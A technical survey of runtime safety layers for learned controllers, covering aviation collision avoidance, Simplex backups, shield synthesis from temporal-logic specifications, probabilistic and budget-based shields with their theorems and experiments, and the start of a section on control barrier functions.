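According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Nobody can rerun these flights without the system, but in some cases there is little doubt that the aircraft would have crashed. Shapiro describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn and was less than four seconds from the ground when the aircraft recovered. The cockpit display recording confirmed that the system had engaged.

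The developers took seriously the danger of the system taking over too early. Shapiro lists their requirements in order of priority as "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, which would be impossible if the system took over whenever a collision was possible. According to Service to America Medals, pilots at first resisted the system because they did not want to give up control and feared nuisance alerts. The system therefore waits until the last instant, and pilots can override it. In 103 test flights, it carried out 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure.

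It guards against only one kind of accident. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* attributes about 24% of F-16 losses to midair collisions, which the system doesn't address. Avoiding the ground is also a favourable case for Simplex because the terrain doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and climbing is nearly always a good way to avoid it.

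### Standards, cars and missing backups

Aviation has a standard for this approach, currently ASTM's F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which developers establish before use that a function meets its safety requirements. ASTM intends the architecture for functions without such assurance, including off-the-shelf products not developed to traditional aerospace standards. The practice also sets requirements for determining the safe boundaries. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including engineers from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration, discussed the revision before ASTM broadened the title from unmanned aircraft to aircraft systems in general.

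Carmakers have begun to sell vehicles with a comparable pairing. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA uses an end-to-end AI stack for the core driving, with learned networks handling everything from sensor data to driving decisions. A classical safety stack runs in parallel to add redundancy and guardrails. *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* (Soares) describes the same pairing in a car designed to support future robotaxis. Such a pairing is Simplex only if the classical stack can take control, and it provides the Simplex guarantee only if engineers have established the states from which that stack can keep the car safe.

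That is much harder to establish for a car than for the cart or an F-16 above a mapped landscape. A car that brakes hard on a motorway may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a railway crossing is not safe. Other drivers also affect which manoeuvres are possible. Desai and colleagues generated their drone's safe controller with existing software tools, but those tools require an explicit model of how the vehicle moves.

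*Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes a method by Nathan Fulton and André Platzer that works even if engineers have verified the backup strategy for only some of the environment's states. While the environment behaves as the model predicts, the learned controller may take only actions that the strategy allows. When the environment departs from the model, the method permits other actions, and training rewards the controller for returning to states that the model covers. This makes harm in unfamiliar situations less likely but does not rule it out.

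## Shields computed from a specification and a model

Bloem, Könighofer and others in formal methods start from the safety requirement. Engineers write down what must never happen and roughly describe how the environment can behave, and an algorithm then works out every action that keeps the system safe forever. A backup controller, by contrast, has to be designed first and protects the system only in states from which it can recover.

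### The case for shields

Formal methods already offered two ways to obtain a correct system. Model checking proves that a finished design satisfies its specification, and reactive synthesis builds a design automatically from a specification. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) argues that both are impractical for complicated systems, because model checking may need too much computation and synthesis needs a complete specification, which can be as hard to write as the design itself.

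A shield needs a specification of only a few critical properties. It does not depend on the design's internals, so engineers can replace the design and keep the shield. Bloem and colleagues add that certification could be simpler, because an authority would need to examine only the shield or the program that computes shields.

This division of labour suits learned controllers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car. The specification covers staying in lane, stopping at red lights and keeping to the speed limit. The car learns the rest, such as how to reach its destination quickly while driving smoothly, which is hard to express in rules.

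### A requirement in temporal logic

Engineers usually write the specification in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. Könighofer (2019), in *Shield Synthesis for AI*, uses a robot that patrols several places and has to go to place C when the way to place S is blocked. The requirement is

G (blocked → X (C U ¬blocked)).

The formula contains three time operators:

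- G means "always": what follows must hold at every step of the run.
- X means "next": what follows must hold one step later.
- U means "until": the left side must hold at every step before the right side becomes true, and the right side must become true at some point.

If the way is blocked at steps 4, 5 and 6 and free at step 7, the formula requires the robot to be at C at steps 5 and 6.

The second half of the definition of "until" requires the right side to become true eventually. If the way stays blocked forever, the robot violates the formula even if it waits at C the whole time. A shield of this kind cannot enforce such a liveness requirement. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, a university lecture by Alechina and Logan, restricts specifications to "always" and "next", combined with "and", "or" and the negation of basic facts. Another solution is the "weak until", written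 W, which does not require the right side to become true.

Alshiekh and colleagues' main example needs only "always" and "next". A learned controller opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot water tank. The tank must not run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. With one step per second, the specification is

G (level > 0) ∧ G (level < 100)
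∧ G ((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G ((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)).

In the second line, a valve that is open now and closed at the next step must stay closed for the two steps after that. The last line is the same rule for opening.

### The automaton and the abstraction

A program translates the formula into a safety automaton, a finite set of states with a rule for moving between them as the system runs. A run satisfies the formula if the automaton never enters its error state. For the tank, the automaton must track the valve's position and how recently it changed. Six states are enough: two in which the valve is free to change, and four in which it has been open or closed for only one or two steps. If the valve changes too soon or the water level leaves the permitted range, the automaton moves to the error state.

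Alechina and Logan note that the automaton translated from a formula can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length, so proponents recommend keeping the specification short.

The algorithm also needs a model of the environment, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction. It can be coarse as long as it covers everything the real environment can do, and it can have finitely many states even if the real environment has infinitely many. For the tank, they divide the water level into 100 bands of one litre. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw off 0 to 1 litre per second, so the level can rise by 0 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open and fall by up to 1 litre per second while it is closed. The abstraction leaves out the heater's energy use, which the controller is supposed to learn to reduce.

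### The safety game

The algorithm combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game between the controller and the environment. Each game state pairs one state of the automaton with one state of the abstraction. At every step the controller chooses an action, and the environment responds in any way the abstraction allows. The controller wins if the game never reaches an unsafe state. For the tank, 6 automaton states and 100 level bands give 600 pairs. Two special states, one for a violation and one for behaviour outside the model, bring the total to 602.

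If the environment does something the abstraction rules out, Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won by the controller. They reason that the controller only has to work in environments that fit the model. Alechina and Logan call this choice "debatable". If a pipe burst and the tank lost three litres in a second with the valve closed, the shield would permit every valve setting from then on, because the abstraction does not allow for such a loss. The tank might then run dry.

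### Working backwards from the unsafe states

To solve the game, the algorithm searches for dangerous states, from which the environment can force a violation whatever the controller does. In the usual method, which Könighofer and colleagues describe, the algorithm starts with the set of unsafe states and adds every state where the environment can answer any controller action with a move that leads into the set. It repeats this step until it reaches a fixed point, where there are no more states to add. The time this takes is proportional to the size of the game.

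For the cart on its track, the specification is G (d ≥ 0). The automaton needs no memory, so the game states are just the pairs (d, v) of free cells and speed. The model allows only one response to each action. The unsafe states are those with d below 0.

| Round | States added | What happens if the cart brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 2), (0, 3), (1, 3) | it crashes in this step |
| 2 | (2, 3) | it reaches (0, 2), which is already in the set |
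| 3 | none | |

Coasting or accelerating is no better in any of these four states. The algorithm stops after the third round, and every other state with d ≥ 0 is safe.

The safe states form the winning region, where the controller can stay safe whatever the environment does. Each of these states has at least one action that keeps the system in the region however the environment responds, and the shield allows exactly these actions. At (3, 2) it blocks acceleration, which leads to (0, 3), and allows coasting and braking, as the Simplex decision module did.

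The tank's shield accounts for later steps in the same way. Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which can add as much as 6 litres, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. Closing the valve commits the controller to three seconds without inflow, during which the level may fall by 3 litres, so the shield keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. The algorithm derived both limits from the three-second rule and the flow rates, and Alshiekh and colleagues didn't write either into the specification.

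### What an unpredictable environment changes

Suppose a tailwind can push a moving cart one extra cell in any step. Braking from speed 2 now uses up to two cells, and braking from speed 3 uses up to three and leaves the cart at speed 2. The winning region shrinks to states with at least two free cells at speed 2 and at least five at speed 3. At (3, 2), coasting would leave the cart at speed 2 with one free cell or none, so the shield now permits only braking.

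A specification is realisable if some controller can satisfy it for every environment behaviour the model allows. In a safety game, this means the starting state lies in the winning region. If it does not, no shield can give an absolute guarantee, and the engineers have to relax the specification or justify ruling out some of the environment's behaviour.

A realisable specification can still give a useless shield. If the model allowed the cart's brakes to fail at any step, every state in which the cart moves would be dangerous. The shield could then satisfy the specification only by never letting a cart that starts at rest move. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that this worst-case view can be too conservative, since it treats very unlikely events the same as likely ones. Shields that tolerate a limited risk are meant for such cases.

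### The winning region and the backup's recoverable states

For the original cart, the winning region is the set of states in which d is at least v(v − 1)/2. This is also the set of states recoverable under the backup "always brake", because no other controller can stop the cart in fewer cells.

A backup's recoverable states are generally only part of the winning region. If the cart could also turn onto a long, empty side track, it could avoid a crash from (2, 3) by turning, so (2, 3) would be in the winning region. The cart would still crash from (2, 3) under "always brake", so a Simplex decision module with that backup would keep the cart out of (2, 3), even though the shield would permit it.

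### What minimal interference means

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is correct and that it interferes as little as possible. To prove correctness, they show that the system starts in the winning region, every state there has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action keeps the system in the region. The shield therefore never runs out of actions, and the system never violates the specification as long as the environment fits the abstraction.

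Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if it has to. For any blocked action, Alshiekh and colleagues construct a second environment that agrees with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, and in which every response the abstraction allows has a positive probability. If the shield permitted the action in this environment, a violation could follow however well the controller behaved afterwards. The observations so far don't distinguish this environment from the actual one, so the shield must block the action.

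The proof is relative to the abstraction. A shield built for the cart with a tailwind would also block coasting at (3, 2) in a hall with no wind, and would still count as minimally interfering. A more precise model would let the shield permit more actions, but it takes more work to write and usually produces a larger game.

### Shields for hardware

Bloem and colleagues first developed shields for digital circuits and similar reactive systems, which read an input and produce an output at every step. Some earlier enforcement methods halted a program that was about to break a rule, or held back its outputs until they were known to be harmless. Neither approach works for a traffic light, which has to show some signal at every moment.

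Their example is a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The lights must never be green for both roads, both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. A shield can enforce the first two rules from the current signals alone, but the third also requires the previous signals.

After the shield corrects a signal, the controller continues as if its own output had taken effect. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller outputs green for both roads. The shield can leave the farm road on green or switch both lights to red, but it cannot tell which of these was the intended output. Bloem and colleagues' shield assumes that the intended output was one of the permitted ones and tracks all the possibilities until later outputs narrow them down.

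A k-stabilizing shield may change the controller's outputs for at most k steps in a row, counting from the step in which the controller makes a violation unavoidable. If the controller makes a second error during this recovery period, the shield goes into a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the specification but no longer minimizes its changes. The program that computes the shield starts with k = 1 and raises k until it finds a shield or reaches a preset limit.

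To test the traffic-light shield, Bloem and colleagues planted two faults in a controller. With the first, the controller sometimes switched the green light directly from the farm road to the highway. The shield made both lights red for one step, then let the highway's light turn green in the next. With the second, the farm road's light stayed green when an emergency vehicle approached, and the shield switched it to red. The shield took a fraction of a second to compute.

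The method sometimes failed on larger specifications. Bloem and colleagues tried nine combinations of properties of a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared connection. They obtained shields for six, in 0.1 to 242 seconds. The other three produced no result within an hour, although their automata had only 12, 17 and 23 states. This is probably because the method tracks sets of states. An automaton with 12 states has 4,096 such sets, and one with 23 has more than 8 million. Bloem and colleagues say that the critical properties of a real system are usually much simpler than these.

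They also turned some liveness requirements into safety requirements by adding a deadline. A shield for "p happens within 256 steps" took 33 seconds to compute. For a more complicated requirement, that p must follow q before r happens, the shield took 5.4 seconds to compute with a 12-step deadline and 377 seconds with a 16-step deadline.

### When recovery cannot be guaranteed

For some specifications, no value of k works, because a single violation can lead to an unlimited number of corrections. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) reports this problem for a drone that follows waypoints chosen by a human operator and planning software. One rule requires the drone to leave a restricted zone within two steps. If the planner orders it to stay longer, the shield sends it to a neighbouring waypoint. The planner continues as though the drone were still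 in the zone, so its next waypoint may be one that the drone cannot reach directly, in which case the shield has to correct that order as well. An unlucky series of orders can prevent the drone's position from ever again matching the one the planner assumes.

Humphrey and colleagues proposed admissible shields for this problem. If the shield can guarantee recovery within some number of steps, it does so. Otherwise it chooses the correction that could end the deviation soonest if the planner's later orders happen to help, for instance by telling the drone to wait at the position the planner assumes. These shields also keep trying to recover after further errors, whereas a k-stabilizing shield would stop keeping its changes small. They always enforce the safety rules, but no longer guarantee a time by which the operator's orders will take full effect again.

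### Shields for learning agents

Alshiekh and colleagues adapted shields to reinforcement learning and dropped the limit on deviations. They could do this because a learned controller observes the state that results from the corrected action and chooses its next action from that state. Its actions therefore continue to match the actual state, unlike those of the drone's planner.

Their shield can work as a pre-shield or a post-shield. They also let the controller submit several actions in order of preference. A post-shield can then take the first safe one, and it substitutes its own action only if none is safe. Both forms are active from the first step of training. A post-shield has to stay in place after training, since the controller may never learn to avoid the actions that the shield corrects.

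The researchers tested shields in several simulated tasks, one of them only in the conference version of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), a maze modelled on the game Pac-Man:

| Task | What the shield had to prevent | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | hitting a wall, or staying on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 seconds |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid | hitting a wall or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds |
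| Car driving around a block | hitting a wall | 2 seconds |
| Water tank | running dry, overflowing, or switching the valve too soon | under 1 second |
| Maze with one ghost | meeting the ghost | under 7 seconds |

On the grids, only the unshielded robots had negative total rewards, because they were penalized for breaking the rules. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. In the maze, the shielded player cleared the game from the first episode. Shielded controllers also learned faster in most of these tasks.

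The car example shows that a coarse abstraction can be useful. The shield's only input was which sides of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away. In each step, the car moves 3 pixels and can turn by up to 7.5 degrees, so its tightest circle has a radius of about 23 pixels. Sixty pixels therefore leaves ample room to turn, and the shield did not need the car's exact position.

In a further test, the learned controller played the Atari game Seaquest from images of the screen. The shield made its submarine surface before the oxygen ran out, and kept it from surfacing with no divers on board while it still had enough oxygen. With the shield, the controller never broke these rules and played about as well as it did without one. However, the shield took the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the game's simulator. A real vehicle would have to get these values from sensors,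 whose readings can be wrong.

These tests show that researchers can compute shields quickly for small, well-understood problems. The abstractions of the two grids were exact, and all the environments were simulations whose rules the researchers knew. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how hard it is to write a correct abstraction for a physical system. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but they consider it unavoidable because without a model there is no way to know which actions are safe in which states.

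Könighofer reported in 2019 that the full Pac-Man game had a huge state space and that a shield with an absolute guarantee was "not realizable", presumably because several ghosts moving in the worst possible way can corner the player. The group instead modelled how each ghost tends to move and settled for probabilistic guarantees.

### TempestPy and the remaining work

Shielding has seen little use outside the groups that developed it. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) attribute this to two obstacles. First, the only tool they knew of that computed shields for probabilistic environments was their own, Tempest, which ran from the command line, while most reinforcement learning researchers work in Python. To use a shield, a researcher had to read Tempest's output table and write code to connect it to the training program. Second, writing the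 model requires skill in a specialised modelling language and judgement about which details matter for safety.

In June 2026 they released TempestPy, a Python library meant to remove the first obstacle. The user supplies four things:

- a model of the environment in PRISM, a language for describing systems with probabilities and several players;
- a safety property, such as never reaching a state marked "unsafe";
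- a threshold for the highest acceptable risk;
- a translation function, which converts each observation of the controller into a state of the model.

Before training, TempestPy calculates the risk of every action in every state, assuming that the controller acts as safely as possible afterwards. If the risk threshold is zero and the model treats the environment as an opponent in a game, the result is an absolute shield. The new version of Tempest adds a sound method for calculating risks in such games, which it previously lacked.

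Two wrappers then connect the shield to Gymnasium, the standard Python interface between learning programs and their environments. PreShieldWrapper applies the shield as a pre-shield and works only with algorithms that accept a list of allowed actions. If no action meets the threshold, the wrapper allows the least risky ones. PostShieldWrapper applies the shield as a post-shield and works with any algorithm. The user decides how it replaces an unsafe action. The replacement could be a fixed action such as braking, the safest action available, or the safe action that the controller rates highest.

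Pranger and Könighofer offer only a partial solution to the second obstacle. Their MiniGridSafe extends a popular collection of grid worlds with slippery floors, unreliable controls and other moving agents. It generates the PRISM model automatically, and its environments need no translation function.

They tested the tools on two of these worlds, with five training runs for each setting. In the first, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. Shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept the number of falls small, while the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the second, an adversary patrolled the grid. With a threshold of zero, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoided the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it and was caught more often as training went on.

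In both tests the program generated the model from the environment, so the two matched by construction. The results confirm that the software works, but they don't show how a shield performs when a person wrote its model and may have made mistakes. Pranger and Könighofer call building faithful models for other environments a "formidable challenge".

The size of the model also limits shielding. Könighofer and colleagues write that the most advanced shielding methods can handle billions of states, though real applications may need far more. TempestPy lists every state of the model individually, which its developers say confines it to small state spaces. They plan to add a more compact representation and automatic translations for other collections of environments, including one for robotics.

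*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead learns the safety-relevant part of the missing model from data. The method allows for error in the learned probabilities and computes the shield from this cautious model. As the model improves, the shield can permit more actions. The safety guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty.

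## Shields that allow a limited risk

In many real systems, no shield can rule out harm entirely. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone sharing airspace with other aircraft, which may behave very irregularly. Sensors and motors also fail occasionally, and, as with the cart's brakes, a shield that assumes a failure could happen at any step may permit almost no actions. Engineers can instead assign each failure a probability and require that the system's probability of reaching a bad state be at most p. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) suggests a limit of 0.5% for a self-driving taxi's collisions with other cars.

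### Judging each action by the risk that remains

To build such a shield, a program calculates the risk of every action, as TempestPy does. Let V(s) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state from state s, with V(s) = 1 if s is itself bad. The risk of action a in state s is then

R(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In every state that is not bad, V(s) is the smallest R(s, a) among the available actions.

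Suppose the cart's brakes fail in one braking attempt out of 100, leaving its speed unchanged. At d = 3 and v = 2, the risks are:

| Action | Next state | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | d = 2, v = 1, or d = 1, v = 2 if the brakes fail | about 0.0002 |
| Coast | d = 1, v = 2 | about 0.02 |
| Accelerate | d = 0, v = 3 | 1 |

After coasting, the cart must brake successfully twice, so its risk of crashing is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. An absolute shield would treat braking and coasting alike, since both can end in a crash.

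Könighofer and colleagues' shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold ε. With ε = 0.05 the cart may brake or coast, but with ε = 0.01 it may only brake. They usually count only harm within the next h steps, where h might be the length of the mission or the life of the battery. Without such a horizon, the shield could be almost as strict as an absolute one, because an unlikely event that can happen at every step will almost surely happen eventually. A failure with probability 0.001 per step has about a 63% chance of occurring within 1,000 steps.

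The earlier δ-shield of Jansen and colleagues compares each action with the safest one available. It allows an action if δ · R(s, a) ≤ V(s), for a chosen δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one, so the cart could not coast. This shield always allows at least one action, even where every action is dangerous. But if the safest action has no risk, any δ above 0 blocks every action that has any risk.

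### How permitted risks add up

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. Könighofer and colleagues show this with an agent that takes four steps. At each step it chooses between action A, which is harmless, and action B, which causes harm with probability 0.1. The probability of harm over all four steps must not exceed 0.1.

The shield allows B at the first step because an agent that takes B once and A from then on comes to harm with probability exactly 0.1. If the agent survives, the same calculation applies at the next step, so the shield allows B again. An agent that takes B at all four steps comes to harm with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, which is more than three times the limit even though the shield allowed every action.

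Könighofer and colleagues accepted this flaw after considering two stricter rules. One allows B only if the agent has not taken it before. They object that such rules are hard to compute and tend to be overcautious, since they count past risks against the agent even when no harm resulted. The other forbids B altogether, which works in this example but in other models can block every action even though a safe policy exists.

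The simpler shield can still reduce harm. In a test with a simulated drone flying among buildings in wind, lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training.

### Why a safe shield must block some safe policies

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, asked what a shield can guarantee about the whole run. They define a shield as a function of two things, the history so far and the agent's current choice. The choice may be random, such as "A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3". They would like a shield to meet two requirements:

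- Safety: whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded agent reaches a bad state with probability at most p.
- Permissiveness: if a policy meets this limit on its own, the shield never changes its choices.

An absolute shield meets both when p = 0. Heck and colleagues prove that for every p strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which no shield meets both.

Their proof uses a fork where the agent goes left or right at random, each with probability 0.5. On either side the agent can wait, which is harmless, or jump, which always causes harm. If the probability of harm is limited to 0.5, an agent that jumps only on the left stays within the limit, and so does one that jumps only on the right, but one that jumps on both sides is certain to come to harm.

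Suppose the agent is on the left and chooses to jump. If the shield blocks the jump, it interferes with the agent that jumps only on the left, whose policy is safe. If the shield permits the jump, it must block jumps on the right, since otherwise the agent that jumps on both sides would exceed the limit. But then it interferes with the agent that jumps only on the right. Either way, the shield fails one of the requirements. Adding a random step before the fork extends the proof to other limits.

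The difficulty is that the limit covers every path the run could have taken, while the shield can observe only the current one. Heck and colleagues point out that the decisions of a shield with both properties would depend on what the policy does on paths that the current run never visited.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since a shield cannot observe the other paths, it has to make an assumption about them. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible there. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken. Each step adds

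(probability of getting this far) × (risk of the choice − lowest achievable risk).

The shield permits a choice if the total stays at or below p − V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. In the four-step example, the first B adds 0.1 and uses up the allowance. A second B would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield replaces it with A, and the run's risk stays at 0.1.

Keeping a total is enough there because a run without harm can follow only one sequence of states, but it is not enough at the fork. A jump on either side adds 0.5, which is within the allowance, so the shield permits both jumps and the agent is certain to come to harm. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that some safe policy could have made the choices on the observed path.

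The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on the other paths and permits a risky choice only once the agent has acted safely enough to offset the risk. In the four-step example, it allows only A for the first three steps and then allows B at the last. At the fork, it blocks both jumps. It always keeps the run within the limit, but it blocks many safe policies.

A saturated shield is safe and cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. At the fork, one saturated shield permits jumps only on the left and another only on the right. A third permits a jump with probability up to 0.5 on each side. Each blocks some safe policies that another would allow, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for finding one.

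The program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and loosens it step by step, using records of what the agent tries to do. It goes through the recorded choices in turn and permits each one if even the most dangerous policy allowed by the loosened shield would stay within the risk limit. The order matters because permitting a useless risk early can leave no room under the limit for a useful one.

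The program can do this offline, from a log, or online, while the agent is running. The online version blocks a new choice the first time and may permit it from the next run onwards. Updating the shield during a run would break the guarantee. If the agent went left at the fork, the program would add the left jump to the permitted set just in time for the agent to use it. The same would happen on the right, so the agent could jump whichever way it went.

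### Tests of the new shields

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a slippery corridor, two drone delivery grids and a power manager that has to serve requests before a battery runs out. They combined each model with three agents and three risk limits. The table shows two of these 36 combinations, both with a "greedy" agent that ignores safety. For each shield it gives the probability of harm and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

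| Shield | Larger drone grid, limit 20%: harm, choices allowed | Power manager, limit 5%: harm, choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2%, all | 47.9%, all |
| Absolute | 0%, 16.0% | 0%, 77.1% |
| Additive δ-shield | 13.9%, 91.5% | 47.9%, about 100% |
| Optimistic | 58.6%, 96.7% | 16.1%, about 100% |
| Pessimistic | 0%, 16.0% | 0%, 76.7% |
| Built online | 19.7%, 73.3% | 4.7%, 83.9% |
| Built offline | 20.0%, 74.3% | 5.0%, 84.8% |

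The additive δ-shield limits the difference, rather than the ratio, between an action's risk and that of the safest action. On the drone grid it stayed within the limit and allowed more choices than the constructed shields did, but with the power manager it had no noticeable effect. Because the shield has no guarantee, an engineer cannot tell in advance which outcome to expect. In all four models the agent could avoid harm entirely, so the original δ-shield behaved like the absolute shield.

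The pessimistic shield was hardly more useful than the absolute one. The constructed shields used most of the permitted risk in these two cases, but for an agent that acted at random on the smaller drone grid, they allowed almost nothing more than the absolute shield did.

Building a permissive shield takes a lot of data. Heck and colleagues built the offline shields from a million recorded steps, although at the 20% limit most were almost as permissive after 40,000. A shield that ignores history needs less memory and sometimes performed as well, but on the larger drone grid it allowed only 16.0% of the greedy agent's choices. All these shields also require the model's exact probabilities.

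### A risk budget that the agent divides

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, took a different approach, in which the agent has to plan its own risk. The agent starts with a budget equal to the limit p. At every step it chooses an action and also assigns a budget to each state that might come next. The assignment has to meet two conditions:

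- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probability of each next state, is at most the current budget.
- No state receives a budget below its lowest achievable risk V, so a bad state always receives 1.

In the four-step example, the agent starts with a risk budget of 0.1. If it takes B, it reaches the bad state with probability 0.1. That state receives a budget of 1, which uses 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, the entire starting budget. If the agent survives, it has no budget left and can never take B again. If it takes A instead, it keeps the full 0.1 for later.

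At the fork the agent has a risk allowance of 0.5, and the allowances it assigns to the left and right sides can average no more than that. It can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, which lets it jump only on the left, or do the reverse. It can also assign 0.5 to each side and jump with probability 0.5 wherever it lands. It cannot assign 1 to both, because the average would be 1. The agent can therefore follow any safe policy at the fork but not the unsafe one.

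The two conditions guarantee that the probability of reaching a bad state never exceeds p. The expected budget starts at p and never rises. Since the budget is 1 in every bad state, that probability is at most the expected budget.

### Probabilities learned from samples

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends this budget to environments where the exact transition probabilities are unknown. A program tries each action in each state many times, counts the outcomes, and computes an interval for each probability. If an action causes harm in 5 of 100 trials, the standard 95% interval runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. If it causes harm in 500 of 10,000 trials, the interval lies within half a percentage point of 5%.

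All the intervals have to be right at once, so each needs a much higher confidence than the whole set. In a model with 1,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval may be wrong with probability at most 0.00005. An outcome that never occurs in the samples may still be possible. The researchers therefore assume either that they know which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has a known minimum probability.

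When the agent divides its budget, the shield requires the weighted average to stay within the current budget even for the worst probabilities within the intervals. In the 100-trial example, with that interval, the shield would count the action's risk of immediate harm as 11.3%, not 5%.

The researchers prove that their shield is sound, meaning that every policy it allows meets the limit for all probabilities in the intervals. If the intervals contain the true values, these policies are also safe in the real environment. The shield is also optimal, meaning that for every safe policy there is one that follows the shield's rules and earns at least as much reward. Optimality requires exact values for the lowest achievable risks.

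Using approximate values may reduce the total reward. If the total reward always lies between −B and B, the largest error in these values is e, and the starting state's calculated risk is m below the limit, the loss is at most 2B · e/(e + m). For e = 0.001 and m = 0.049, this is 4% of B.

Optimality also requires each history in the simplified model to correspond to only one history in the full model. The researchers' simplified Pac-Man model has 4,624 states and leaves out the coins, which can have up to 2²⁸ arrangements. Pac-Man's path determines which coins remain, so this model seems to meet the condition. One of their video-streaming tests seems not to, because its simplified model leaves out a data buffer that fills and empties at random. The safety proof does not need this condition.

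They tested the method on two versions each of media streaming, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. For comparison, they also built shields that treated the observed frequencies as exact. Those shields often broke the safety limit with small or moderate numbers of samples, while the robust shields stayed within it. However, small samples made the intervals wide and the robust shield very cautious. In the version of Pac-Man with slippery movement, the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

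The safety tests used only 15 test runs for each of three training runs, or 45 in total. A shield that broke the rules in 3% of runs, three times the strictest limit tested, would have about a 25% chance of showing no violations in 45 runs. The evidence that the robust shields respect strict limits therefore comes mainly from the proof.

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a related method that needs no model. It trains a second network to estimate future harm and uses the estimates to enforce the budget. How far the expected harm can exceed the limit during training depends on how accurate this network is.

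### How the budget avoids the impossibility theorem

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can be safe and leave every safe policy alone, yet *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield that is safe and admits every safe policy. The results probably differ because the two use the word "shield" for different things. Heck and colleagues' shield receives only the history and the current choice, so it lacks information about other paths. The budget shield also receives the agent's division of its budget, which covers states that the run may never reach. At the fork, an agent that assigns 1 to the left and 0 to the right commits, before it knows where it will land, to not jumping on the right.

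This reading is an inference, because *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* does not discuss the theorem, but both groups' descriptions fit it. Heck and colleagues group the 2025 budget method with work on "training policies that account for their own safety budget". Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall stress that their shield restricts the agent in an enlarged model that includes the budget, not in the original model.

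The difference matters for an already trained controller, because an ordinary network outputs an action but no budgets. An engineer could add a fixed rule that divides the budget for the network, but the rule and the shield together would then depend only on the history and the current choice, so the theorem would apply again.

The software in the robust shielding experiments already uses such a rule. The network chooses the probabilities of its actions, and the program raises the budgets of all possible next states by the same amount, as far as the limit allows. At the fork, each side would get 0.5, so an agent could not follow the safe policy of always jumping on the left and never on the right. The rule still guarantees safety, but it no longer guarantees that the agent can do as well as the best safe policy.

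## Filters that change a continuous command as little as possible

Most of the shields described so far choose from a short list of actions, such as braking or coasting. A robot's motors accept any speed within a range, and a safety layer that only refuses an unsafe speed leaves the robot without a command. Control engineers therefore build safety filters, which replace an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. The filter must quickly determine which commands are safe, either by using a function that engineers worked out in advance or by computing a new plan at every step.

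### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h assigns every state a number that is zero or more in safe states and negative in all others. For a robot that must stay at least 1 metre from a wall, a suitable function is h = d − 1, where d is the robot's distance from the wall in metres.

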